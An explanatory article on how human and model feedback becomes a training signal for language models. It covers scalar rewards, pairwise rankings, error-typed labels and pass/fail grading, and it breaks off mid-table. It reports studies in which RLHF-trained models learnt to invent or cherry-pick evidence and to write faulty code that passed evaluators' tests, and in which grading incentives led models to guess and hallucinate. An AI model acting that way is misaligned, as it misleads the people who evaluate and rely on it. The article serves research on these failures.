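# Scalar rewards, pairwise rankings and the kinds of error they leave out

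## How a judgement of an answer becomes a training signal

Developers train a large language model in two broad stages. The model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. In the second stage, post-training, developers refine its behaviour with feedback on answers it has written. This feedback comes from people, from other models and, often in mathematics and programming, from programs that check the answers. It mostly takes one of two forms. A scalar reward is a single number for an answer, or for one step of it. A pairwise ranking is a judgement that one of two answers is better, with no reason given.

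Critics argue that both formats leave out too much. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) point out in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* that a single overall score does not explain why one answer beats another. The same is true of a bare choice between two answers. If an answer contains a false date, developers would presumably like the model to learn something about dates, but they pass on only a low score or a lost comparison. How much this matters depends on how training uses the judgement to change the model.

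### From the annotator to the policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually runs as follows. An annotator reads a prompt with one or two answers and records a judgement. Developers fit a reward model to many such judgements, and it predicts a reward for answers that no annotator has seen. The language model in training, called the policy, then writes new answers. The reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so.

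If annotators give scores, the reward model can simply learn to predict the score. Comparisons need a bridge from choices to numbers, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every answer a reward r and sets the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B at:

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

If the reward model scores A higher than B by 1, the predicted probability that an annotator chooses A is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 0.73. A gap of 0 gives 0.5 and a gap of 2 gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices more probable. The loss for one pair is minus the logarithm of the probability of the observed choice. With a gap of 1 and an annotator who chose A, the loss is 0.31, and the update widens the gap with a strength of 1 − 0.73 = 0.27. If the annotator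 chose B instead, the loss is 1.31, and the update narrows the gap with a strength of 0.73.

Those strengths depend only on the current gap and the choice. An annotator who picked A after an hour of checking sources and one who picked it because they liked its bullet points produce the same update. The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding 10 to every reward would change nothing. A high reward therefore does not mean that an answer is correct, and even the winner of a pair may be wrong. Some methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the pairs. They usually keep the Bradley-Terry assumption, and the label holds no more information than before.

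Where a task has a checkable result, developers often replace the reward model with a verifier, a model or program that checks an answer or its steps during training. The simplest signal from a verifier is an outcome reward: 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if it is not. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek, converts such rewards into updates by sampling several answers to the same prompt and computing an advantage for each:

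advantage = the answer's own reward − the mean reward of its group

A positive advantage makes an answer more probable and a negative one makes it less probable. (The original version also divides by the group's standard deviation, which changes the size of the advantage but not its sign.) If one answer in a group of four is correct, the mean reward is 0.25, so the correct answer gets an advantage of +0.75 and the others get −0.25 each. If all four fail, the mean and every advantage are 0, and the group contributes nothing to the update apart from any separate penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point. This happens even if one answer went wrong only in the last line of arithmetic and the other three were nonsense from the start, because all four get the same outcome reward. A group in which every answer succeeds also gives zero advantages, though the policy has less to learn in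 that case.

### Why comparisons became standard

Lambert observes in *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF that people can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they could produce the better one themselves. A comparison therefore takes less effort than a model answer or a written critique. Its advantage over a rating is less clear. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) note in *The Benefits of Diversity* that a rating often takes one click, while a comparison requires the annotator to hold two items in mind.

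Annotators use rating scales differently, so one may give a 4 where another gives a 3. Good items also cluster at the maximum rating, which then no longer separates them. Comparisons don't need a shared scale. Most of the published findings that Fageot and colleagues review favour comparisons, with one exception. In their own simulations on synthetic data, however, a mixture of ratings and comparisons did better than either alone for a fixed budget when the order of the top items mattered most and the comparisons concentrated on those items.

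According to Lambert, almost everyone trains on comparisons, reduces them to a chosen and a rejected answer, and keeps any ratings as supplementary data. Written critiques and labels on particular words are alternatives, but few developers use them extensively, because they are harder to collect.

Many annotators also record how strongly they prefer the answer they choose. An ordinal label grades this preference, for example as "better" or "slightly better". *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta's Llama team collected four such levels for Llama 3, then treated the top two as identical and discarded the other two. The paper proposes keeping the levels by giving each a number. "Slightly better" could be 0.75, meaning that 75% of people would prefer the first answer, and the reward model would then be trained to predict a probability of 0.75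 instead of 1.

In the earlier case, a gap of 1 gives a predicted probability of 0.73. A plain label for A widens the gap with a strength of 0.27, while a "slightly better" label does so with a strength of only 0.02, because the prediction is already close to its target. The prediction matches the graded label exactly at a gap of about 1.1, but no finite gap makes it match the plain label.

Liu and colleagues tested this on two small reward models. With five levels instead of two, accuracy on an outside benchmark rose from 76.7% to 81.0% for a Llama model and from 82.4% to 85.8% for a Gemma model. Accuracy on held-out data of the same kind as the training set barely changed. However, a larger reward model, rather than human annotators, generated the graded labels, in a way that made each level match its stated probability on average. The gains therefore measure the benefit of well-calibrated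 levels, and real annotators may not mean 75% when they tick "slightly better". Even perfectly calibrated levels would add only the size of a preference and would not record the reason for it.

### Five things that feedback can carry

The table separates five kinds of information that "richer feedback" can provide: whether an answer is wrong, how bad it is, what kind of error it contains, where the error is, and how to fix it. A format may supply one of these without the others. A typed label here is a tag such as "factual error" or "omission".

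| | Score | Pairwise ranking | Typed label | Critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer is wrong | Yes for pass/fail; otherwise only if the scale has a cut-off | No; both answers may be wrong, or neither | Yes | Yes, if the writer includes it |
| How bad it is | Overall quality only, and not for pass/fail | No; ordinal labels add the size of the gap | Only with a severity label | Yes, if the writer includes it |
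| What kind of error | No | No | Yes | Yes, if the writer includes it |
| Where the error is | Only if each step has its own score | No | Only if the label marks a passage | Yes, if the writer includes it |
| How to fix it | No | No, though the winner may serve as an example | No | Yes, if the writer includes it |

The condition in the last column matters because some critiques, such as "This is poor", contain less information than a score of 2 out of 5. A critique is also free text, so something has to interpret it before it can change the policy. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey that has not yet been peer reviewed, finds that developers often reduce critiques to a score or a preference at this stage. Typed labels can lose detail in the same way if developers combine them into one number with a weighted sum before updating the policy.

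### One preference and its possible reasons

In a hypothetical example, a user asks for a short leaflet about a painkiller that gives the year it came onto the market and a warning about alcohol. Answer A includes the warning but makes up the year. Answer B gives the right year but omits the warning. An annotator prefers B.

The annotator may have noticed both faults and thought invention worse than omission. Or the annotator may never have checked the year, minded the missing warning, and still chosen B because it read better. Perhaps the annotator missed the false year and found the warning tiresome, so the omission counted in B's favour. Bradley-Terry rewards can express all three explanations. In the table below, the rewards start from zero, r(A) is the effect of the false year, and r(B) is the effect of the missing warning plus the effect of B's style.

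| Reading | False year | Missing warning | B's style | r(B) − r(A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invention is worse than omission | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| B read better and nobody checked the year | 0 | −1 | +2 | 1 |
| The warning was unwelcome | 0 | +1 | 0 | 1 |

All three put B ahead by 1, so all three give the observed choice a probability of 0.73 and a loss of 0.31. The label can't distinguish them, yet they would train very different policies. The first would teach the policy to avoid invented dates, the second would reward polish without penalizing inventions, and the third would teach the policy to drop safety warnings. A choice between two answers holds at most one bit of information, and here that bit records only the sign of a sum. Scores would not help much, because all three readings would still be possible if an annotator gave A 3 out of 5 and B 4 out of 5.

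*Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, a study of reward learning, gives the example of a forager who prefers one mushroom to another and may care about its colour, its shape or its weight. The study deals with this ambiguity by asking about the features as well as the whole mushroom. For the leaflet, that would mean asking the annotator which answer was more accurate and which was more complete.

### What many preferences reveal together

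Besides asking annotators, one can test the three readings on other pairs, where they predict different results. If two leaflets differ only in a false year, the accurate one should win 88% of the time under the first reading and half the time under the other two. If they differ only in whether they include the warning, the leaflet with the warning should win 73% of the time under the first and second readings and 27% under the third. A hundred or so pairs of each sort would distinguish the readings without any annotator having to name an error.

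Real pairs differ in many ways at once, but a logistic regression can estimate a weight for each difference, provided that the differences do not always occur together. It does this by predicting each choice from the differences between the two answers. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) applied this method in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* to users' votes on roughly 5,200 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people choose between two models' answers. GPT-4-Turbo rated both answers on nearly all of 29 properties, including the number of minor, moderate and severe errors.

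Other things being equal, an answer with fewer severe errors won 62.9% of the time with human judges. The figure was 52.5% for moderate errors and 49.0% for minor ones, so users barely reacted to minor errors. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the answer with fewer severe errors won 76.2% of the time. The human votes therefore contained a measurable but modest penalty for severe errors. The true penalty may be somewhat larger, because the regression assumed at the outset that weights lie close to zero and because the error counts were imperfect. Four of the paper's authors checked a sample and agreed with 85.1% of the detected errors.

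These weights distinguish errors by severity. GPT-4-Turbo had also sorted the errors into four types (factual errors, contradictions, mathematical errors and coding errors), but Li and colleagues pooled the types before fitting. With enough pairs, the method could fit a separate weight for each type, but it needs an error count that doesn't come from the votes.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) automatically find recurring differences, or features, between paired answers instead of starting with a fixed list of properties. A language model describes each feature, and the method then estimates its effect on the choice. Across seven preference datasets, these features captured on average about two thirds of a full reward model's improvement over chance. In one dataset where annotators had explained their choices, 60% of the explanations matched at least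 one feature active in the pair, compared with 33% for random inactive features.

A dataset can reveal a weight only for features that vary between the two answers. If both leaflets always carry the warning, no number of votes will show how much voters value it. The weights are also correlations. In one dataset, Movva and colleagues found that emphasis on sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 percentage points, apparently because the topic was irrelevant to the prompts. A reward model trained on that data could easily learn to penalise the topic itself. They also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, partly because the text representations they used were unlikely to capture correctness. Their success is therefore little evidence that the method works for false facts or miscalculations.

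Averaging can also hide disagreement. If half the annotators hold the first reading of the leaflets and half hold the third, the leaflet with the warning wins half its comparisons, so the estimated weight of a missing warning is zero, even though every annotator cares whether the warning is there.

A reward model learns from the text of thousands of pairs in a similar way to these regressions, which is why less is lost across a dataset than in each label. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* reports that in one large dataset, plain preferences held most of the information needed to recover the majority preference, and scores and written comments added little. However, that result is nearly guaranteed because the majority preference is a tally of plain preferences, and this kind of test does not measure whether feedback identifies an error.

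The reward model also compresses its judgement a second time, by reducing an answer's faults to a single score. Suppose it has correctly learnt a penalty of 2 for a false year and 1 for a missing warning. A new leaflet with a false year gets −2, and so does a leaflet with two missing warnings. The score doesn't identify the fault, so policy training must again isolate the cause statistically, from many sampled answers with different faults. If every answer in a GRPO group gives a false year and the answers are otherwise equally good, each gets −2, the mean is −2, and all the advantages are zero.

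## Preference judgements compared with checks for specific errors

The annotator may have chosen the better-written of the two leaflets without checking the year. Researchers can find out how common this is by asking some people to judge an answer overall and others to check it for particular errors. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo did this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023).

### Overall scores and ten types of error

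"Human Feedback is not Gold Standard" uses ten error types that could occur in almost any task. An answer could be harmful, ungrammatical, repetitive, badly formatted, off topic, factually wrong or self-contradictory. It could refuse a reasonable request, or go beyond what a chatbot can do, for example by offering to make a phone call. The tenth type is inconsistency, where an answer misstates something in the request, such as a summary that changes a figure from the article.

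The 900 answers were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models wrote most of them (MPT 30B Instruct, Falcon 40B Instruct and two sizes of Cohere's Command), and the rest were reference texts from the datasets. Crowdworkers recruited through Prolific marked each error type as present or absent. A separate group rated the overall quality of the same answers from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

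Hosking and colleagues then predicted the overall score from the errors with Lasso, a linear regression that sets small weights to zero. The weight of an error type is the number of points an answer loses when that error is present. Six of the ten types had a nonzero weight, and refusal had the largest. Factual errors and inconsistency lowered the score by much less, although crowdworkers marked each in about 6% of answers and refusals in only about 2%.

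The zero weights of the other four types mean little, because those errors were rare. In the usual formulation of Lasso, with the penalty used here, an error present in 1% of answers gets a weight only if it lowers the score by more than about one point. The same penalty reduces the weight of an error as rare as refusal by roughly half a point, and the weight of factual errors by less than 0.2 points. Because it reduced refusal's weight more, the penalty can't explain why refusal ranked first.

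Label quality may explain part of the difference. On a scale where 1 is perfect, crowdworkers' agreement was 0.94 for refusal and 0.64 for factual errors, which take much more effort to check. Random mistakes in a label pull its estimated weight towards zero, so the raters may have cared about false facts somewhat more than the regression suggests.

Overall impressions also appear to have influenced the error labels. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed an answer that the same model had written for a different prompt. Raters correctly marked these answers down more than 97% of the time. Pairing an answer with the wrong prompt makes it irrelevant but no less factual, and annotators had instructions to judge facts regardless of the request. The error checkers nevertheless marked more factual errors and more contradictions in the misplaced answers, apparently because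 they had already decided the answers were bad.

The error checkers also gave an overall score after checking. Their scores correlated more strongly with almost every error type than did the scores of people who had not been looking for errors. Hosking and colleagues interpret this as priming, meaning that a list of errors changes what people value in an answer. Some of the difference may arise because the same person made both judgements, so a bad first impression would affect both.

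### Assertive wording and unnoticed errors

A further experiment tested whether tone affects the error labels. The models were given hidden instructions to be authoritative and persuasive, to be cautious and uncertain, to use complex language, or to use simple language. A baseline version had no such instruction. Llama 2 13B Chat replaced the reference texts, which exist in only one tone. Separate groups of crowdworkers scored the 1,500 answers, marked the errors in them, and rated the answers' assertiveness and complexity.

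The instructions might also change how many errors an answer really contains, so the authors checked 300 of the answers themselves. The cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and the authors left refusals out of the comparison. The table gives the share of answers marked as containing a factual error.

| Version of the answer | Crowdworkers | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
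| Baseline | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

As the tone became more assertive, the authors found more factual errors and the crowdworkers found fewer. Cautious answers had the fewest errors, apparently because they were shorter and made fewer claims. In the assertive answers, crowdworkers marked factual errors about a tenth as often as the authors did. The pattern for inconsistency was similar. The crowdworkers' rate was 2.6% in assertive answers and 8.5% in cautious ones, while the authors' rates were 19.3% and 14.6%. Complexity made little difference to how often the crowdworkers marked factual errors.

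The authors' figures are rough. Each of the five versions had only about 60 of the 300 answers, so each rate depends on between 6 and 15 factual errors, and the authors concede that they were not strictly unbiased judges. These problems make the differences between tones uncertain, but they are much less likely to account for the overall gap, which was almost fivefold even at baseline.

If developers had asked these crowdworkers to name errors instead of giving scores, most of the false facts would still have gone unmarked. Some of the errors that scores seem to leave out are ones the crowdworkers never noticed, so error-typed feedback alone would not capture them.

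Assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores (0.68), so training on such scores could make models more assertive as a side effect. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Command at the same level of perceived quality. They call this evidence preliminary, and the two models differ in many other ways.

### What later studies found

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared models before and after RLHF to test whether the training makes wrong answers more convincing. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Human evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, and earned twice as much if they were right. In the other task, a model wrote a program and evaluators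 had ten minutes to test it.

RLHF with a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena preferences raised the share of answers that evaluators accepted by 9.4 percentage points, but barely changed the share that were correct. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, evaluators accepted 46.7% of its answers before and 70.2% after. For programs, the same rate rose by 18.3 points. The trained model had learnt to invent or cherry-pick supporting evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' simple tests.

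Wen and colleagues asked evaluators only whether answers were correct, and paid them for accuracy. Persuasive answers still misled the evaluators, so the result supports the point about error labels as well as the one about preferences. However, the time limits were tight, and a developer could give annotators longer.

Better annotation appears to help. For *HelpSteer2*, a preference dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had at least three annotators rate each answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The team clarified its guidelines, removed unreliable annotators and discarded about half of all annotations. The correlation between correctness and helpfulness was 0.94, compared with 0.85 in the first HelpSteer dataset, which had one annotator per answer. The correlation between verbosity and helpfulness fell from 0.26 to 0.06.

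The high correlation between correctness and helpfulness appears to contradict the 2023 finding that overall judgements under-represent factual errors. Wang and colleagues suggest that newer models rarely write incoherent answers, which leaves factual accuracy as the main difference between answers. But each annotator rated all five qualities together, so the impression that distorted the error labels in 2023 could also have made the correctness and helpfulness ratings more similar. Hosking and colleagues avoided this by using separate groups of annotators. A high correlation also does not show that the correctness ratings were right, since an annotator who misses a false date may give high marks for both.

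Other evidence comes from the reasons annotators write for their preferences. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) used a language model to classify these reasons. Only 5.9% mentioned stylistic factors and 1.4% mentioned sycophantic ones, which the paper credits to guidance that told annotators to focus on substance. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), words related to correctness appeared in 62.4% of the reasons for science and mathematics prompts and 55.1% of those for code. The word list was broad, though, and included "complete", "missing" and "informative". Stated reasons are also weak evidence about tone, because someone who trusts an answer for its confident wording will probably write that it is accurate.

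Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that inconsistent responses in two RLHF datasets leaned in particular directions instead of cancelling out. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The data concern harm and values, so the effect may be much larger or smaller for factual errors.

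The 2023 result is most reliable for hurried or lightly trained annotators. Careful annotation probably brings overall judgements closer to perceived correctness, but the HelpSteer studies did not repeat the test of assertive wording.

### Revising answers with and without feedback

Language models now do much of the preference judging. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, September 2026) compares a model's overall preferences with a check on whether one particular problem had gone away. It responds to earlier findings that complaints in users' conversations are too noisy to improve answers.

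For a controlled test, the researchers took 500 difficult prompts, mostly in programming and mathematics, and answers from OpenAI's o3 model. Gemini 3 Flash produced four altered versions of each answer, 2,000 in total, by planting errors of four types: reversing a cause and effect, leaving out a crucial detail, swapping a name or number, or inverting a piece of logic. In one example, a database command for deleting inactive users lost its condition and would have deleted every user. Two annotators checked 64 of the altered answers and confirmed that 92.2% of these were wrong.

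Gemini 3 Flash also wrote feedback in the style of a hurried user, at three levels of detail. The full version explained how to fix the error, the next only named the problem ("I think you mixed up cause and effect."), and the briefest said only that the answer was wrong. A reviser, either Gemini 3 Flash or the much smaller Qwen3-8B, then rewrote the faulty answer twice, once with the feedback and once without. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked each revision against the full feedback to see whether the problem was fixed. In a separate comparison, it chose the better of the two revisions without seeing the feedback.

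The researchers repeated the procedure with 1,000 complaints from real conversations, after filtering out matters of personal taste.

| Reviser and data | Fixed with feedback | Fixed without | Judge preferred revision with feedback | Judge preferred revision without | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, planted errors | 95.6% | 86.3% | 27.2% | 37.8% | 35.0% |
| Small, planted errors | 80.8% | 49.2% | 51.2% | 34.3% | 14.5% |
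| Large, real complaints | 89% | 70% | 32.5% | 55.4% | 12.1% |
| Small, real complaints | 53% | 26% | 35.0% | 51.8% | 13.2% |

Feedback raised the fix rate in every row, but the judge preferred the revisions without feedback in three rows out of four. (For the small reviser and planted errors, the paper also gives fix rates of 77.9% and 42.7%. The feedback helps substantially on either set of figures.)

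A smaller test, with 400 altered answers per reviser, measured how the level of detail in feedback affected revision. The small reviser fixed 49.2% of errors with no feedback, 59.5% when told only that the answer was wrong, 65.9% when told what the problem was, and 80.8% when told how to fix it. Naming the problem, which is roughly what error-typed feedback does, added about 6 points over saying only that the answer was wrong. Giving the correction added another 15. For the large reviser, each level added about 3 points. These gains were all in revising existing answers. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect the benefit to carry over to training, but they did not train a model.

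The exception in the table is the small reviser, Qwen3-8B, with planted errors. Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute this to the gap in ability between reviser and judge. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, could easily recognise errors that Qwen3-8B could not find without help. Gemini 3 Flash is much closer to the judge in ability, so the judge often missed the same errors it did.

The researchers tested this on pairs in which only the revision with feedback had fixed the error, making it the correct choice. For the small reviser, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly in 80.8% of these pairs, and Qwen3-8B, judging its own revisions, did so in 67.6%. For the large reviser, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly in 54.6% of pairs and the reviser itself in 54.4%. They also had Gemini 3 Flash judge the small reviser's pairs. It chose correctly in 87.7% of pairs where it had been able to fix the same error unaided, and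 in 72.2% where it had needed feedback.

These results fit the explanation well, but they don't account for the results on the real complaints, where the same strong judge assessed the same small reviser and still preferred the revisions made without feedback.

### Whether the corrected answers were worse in other ways

A revision can fix the reported problem and still be the worse answer. The reviser may have fixed only that problem, or broken something else in the process. In either case, a judge who preferred the other answer may have been right.

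For planted errors and the large reviser, this could explain the overall result. Feedback made the difference between a fixed and an unfixed error in only 205 of the 2,000 pairs, and in those the judge slightly preferred the corrected revision. The overall preference for revisions without feedback therefore comes entirely from the other pairs, where the judge preferred the revision without feedback about 38% of the time and the one with feedback about 24%. In most of those pairs, both revisions had fixed the error, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues accept that the judge may reasonably prefer the one with other improvements.

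The 205 pairs themselves are harder to explain this way. The judge chose the answer that was still wrong in 39.0% of them and called a tie in 6.3%. Its instructions listed accuracy and factual correctness first among the things to consider. And when the researchers showed it the original answers beside the altered ones, with no other differences, it preferred the originals at least 96.6% of the time. It could usually recognise a planted error in isolation, then, but often failed to do so once the answers differed in other ways. (The comparison is a little unfair, since the 205 pairs contain the errors that were hardest to find.)

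A classification of the revisions suggests that the other differences were in what they improved. Revisions made with feedback more often improved facts, completeness or logic, while those made without it more often improved tone, concision or formatting. The researchers then tried to combine the two kinds of improvement by taking a revision made without feedback that had not fixed the error and revising it again. The judge preferred a second revision with feedback to the single revision by 51.0% to 37.6%, but preferred a second revision without feedback to one with feedback by 57.3% to 28.9%. Even in the 123 cases where only the second revision with feedback had fixed the error, the judge preferred it just 34.2% of the time.

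Both second revisions started from the same polished text, so the judge was not simply penalising an unpolished answer. The second general revision may still have polished the text further than the targeted one, which would make the corrected answer worse in one respect, but it's hard to see why better formatting should outweigh a command that deletes the wrong users. To justify the judge's preference, the corrected answer would have to contain a new and equally serious fault. The annotators could not rule this out, because the answers were long and technical and nobody compared the pairs by hand.

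The results for real complaints are much less certain. With the large reviser, the corrected revision won only 34.0% of the pairs it should have won, compared with 54.0% with the small one. But these figures depend on the automatic check of whether the problem was fixed. That check agreed with human annotators at 0.81 for planted errors and only 0.24 for real complaints, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The check may have counted some revisions as fixed when they were not, and users are sometimes wrong about what needs fixing.

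The planted errors give reasonable evidence that a model's pairwise judgements can miss serious mistakes, but a better check could considerably reduce the figures for real conversations. Training on the 39.0% of verdicts that were wrong would teach the policy to prefer the faulty answer. The ranking format lost no information in those cases, because the judgement was wrong before anyone reduced it to a choice.

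### A rating computed from a critique

Stranges and Yang (2026), in *What Is Missing*, leave the ranking format in place and change how the judge arrives at it. The judge, a language model in their experiments, writes one or two sentences on what an answer leaves out. A second model converts the answer and the critique into vectors, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each text. The rating is the cosine similarity of the answer vector a and the critique vector c:

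rating = (a · c) / (‖a‖ ‖c‖)

The similarity score lies between −1 and 1, and a higher score means the two texts are closer in meaning. If the judge finds nothing missing, the answer gets a 1. The highest-rated answer then counts as the preferred one in ordinary preference training.

Stranges and Yang split the critique vector into a part that points in the same direction as the answer and a part at right angles to it, which they treat as the missing content. With a similarity of 0.8, the part at right angles is √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 times as long as the whole critique vector, and with a similarity of 0.6 it is 0.8 times as long. A critique mainly about things the answer does not mention therefore gets a low rating.

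The clearest advantage of the computed rating over a 1–10 rating is that it produces fewer ties. When the same judge scored each answer out of 10, most scores were 7, 8 or 9. Two answers to the same prompt tied 42.78% of the time, leaving no basis for a preference. With the computed rating, only 2.00% of pairs tied, and the average gap between two answers was about 50% larger (1.40 instead of 0.93 on the ten-point scale). Developers can also read the critique behind a rating, which helps them find faults in the judge.

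Fewer ties are useful only if the new differences reflect quality. In one of the paper's examples, two answers on why plants matter both scored 8, but their computed ratings were 7.58 and 7.42. The higher-rated answer was criticised for not discussing how plants absorb carbon dioxide, although it did mention this. Such a mistaken criticism can raise the rating because it repeats what the answer already contains.

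False facts can have the same effect. Asked to name a sea snake that can stay in fire, the model answered that the yellow-bellied sea snake can withstand brief exposure because of its nervous system and skin secretions. The judge did not object to this claim and asked for more detail on the secretions. The answer got a computed rating of 8.78, against 5.68 for an answer that only named a species. The ordinary scores, 7 and 6, put the two answers in the same order, so the judge was at fault in both systems, but the computed rating widened the gap in favour of the false answer. The computed rating measures whether a critique stays on the answer's topic, and an omission and a false fact can get the same number.

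Training showed little benefit. Stranges and Yang trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with each rating and compared 1,000 answers with those of the original model, using GPT-4o mini as the judge. The model trained with the best version of the new method won 52.0% of comparisons, the one trained with the 1–10 rating won 50.1%, and the one trained with random ratings won 49.9%. The standard error of each figure is about 1.6 percentage points, and the differences were not statistically significant. None of the trained models did measurably better than the original on four standard benchmarks. Since the 1–10 rating did no better than random ratings, the experiment provides little evidence about which rating would be more useful in training that worked.

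## Wrong answers and admissions of ignorance under pass/fail grading

Pass/fail grading gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to everything else. A model that invents a stranger's birthday therefore gets the same grade as one that replies "I don't know", although most users would mind the invention far more. This is about the simplest case of a grading format that treats two kinds of failure as one. Researchers have worked out what behavior this encourages, proposed a fix and tested it in training.

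### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that pass/fail grading helps to explain why models still hallucinate, or confidently state plausible falsehoods, after post-training. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" scores 0. If a model has a probability p of answering correctly, a guess scores p on average, so guessing is better than abstaining whenever p is above zero. Even a random guess at someone's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores about 0.003 on average. Whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, at least one is above zero, so abstaining is never the best choice.

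The argument is mainly about benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular ones and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, while the tenth gave partial credit. Developers use benchmark scores to choose between models and training methods, so the incentive to guess can affect a model even if no training reward contains it. The revised version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers nearly all of them and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors, but its accuracy is slightly lower.

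Reinforcement learning discourages abstaining more directly. In a GRPO group with one correct answer, two wrong ones and one "I don't know", the abstention gets the same negative advantage as the wrong answers. In a group with no correct answer, every advantage is 0. These updates can therefore lower the probability of abstaining but never raise it.

### A penalty for wrong answers

The repair is to make errors cost more than abstentions. Kalai and colleagues start from a confidence threshold t, the probability of being right above which a model should answer. A correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and an error costs t/(1 − t). The average score for answering is then:

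p × 1 − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is better than abstaining when this is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, and the pt terms cancel to leave p > t.

With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty for an error is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2, and the 2026 version gives 3.) A model with 60% confidence in its answer would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 by answering, so it should abstain. At 90% confidence it would average 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so it should answer. Under pass/fail grading it should answer in both cases. The table gives the average score for answering at four thresholds.

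| Threshold | Cost of an error | Model that is 60% sure | Model that is 90% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pass/fail) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | 0 |

A scheme that gives 1 for a correct answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer leads to the same decisions, because it only shifts and rescales the scores.

Exams have penalized wrong answers for decades. Kalai and colleagues also propose stating the penalty in each benchmark question, so that a model can adjust to it, and making this change in the mainstream benchmarks that developers already care about.

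A test of stated scoring on SimpleQA used Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. With a penalty of 1 point per error that the prompt did not mention, the models averaged 0.43, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.07 points per question, respectively. When the prompt explained the scoring, they averaged 0.46, 0.18, 0.22 and 0.14. The models could adjust to the penalty, but not by enough. At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four averaged less than zero and would have done better to abstain on every question. The derivation assumes that a model's estimate of its chance of being right is accurate, and these models' estimates were too high.

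Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. This lowered ordinary accuracy by between 3 and 13 percentage points, so a developer who watched only accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1, it raised the average score of all four models. (It also raised accuracy when the prompt told models always to guess, but there the model picked the better of its two answers, which is a different procedure.)

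### Training with three rewards

Neither version of the paper trains a model with the repaired scoring. The idea of a separate reward for abstaining is older, and *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) credits Godin and colleagues with a 2019 version for question answering. The most thorough test with current methods is in *TruthRL* (2025), by Wei, Yang and colleagues, who trained models using GRPO with rewards of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a hallucination. These rewards correspond to a threshold of 0.5.

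In the group with one correct answer, two wrong ones and one "I don't know", the mean reward is now −0.25. The correct answer gets an advantage of +1.25, the abstention +0.25 and each wrong answer −0.75. If two answers were correct and only one wrong, the abstention would get −0.25 instead. An abstention gains probability when wrong answers outnumber correct ones in its group, and loses it when correct ones outnumber wrong ones. The group itself thus provides a rough estimate of whether the model is more likely to be right than wrong. (Wei and colleagues describe any group with a correct answer as one that penalises abstention, but by their own formula this is true only when correct answers outnumber wrong ones.)

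In their main experiments, Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG, NaturalQuestions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. In one condition the models could consult retrieved documents, and in the other they relied on memory. Another language model compared each answer with a reference answer. As a control, the researchers repeated the training with a two-value reward that gave −1 to both abstentions and wrong answers. The table gives averages over the four question sets, and the answers it leaves out were abstentions.

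| Model and condition | Before training: correct / wrong | Two-value reward: correct / wrong | Three-value reward: correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
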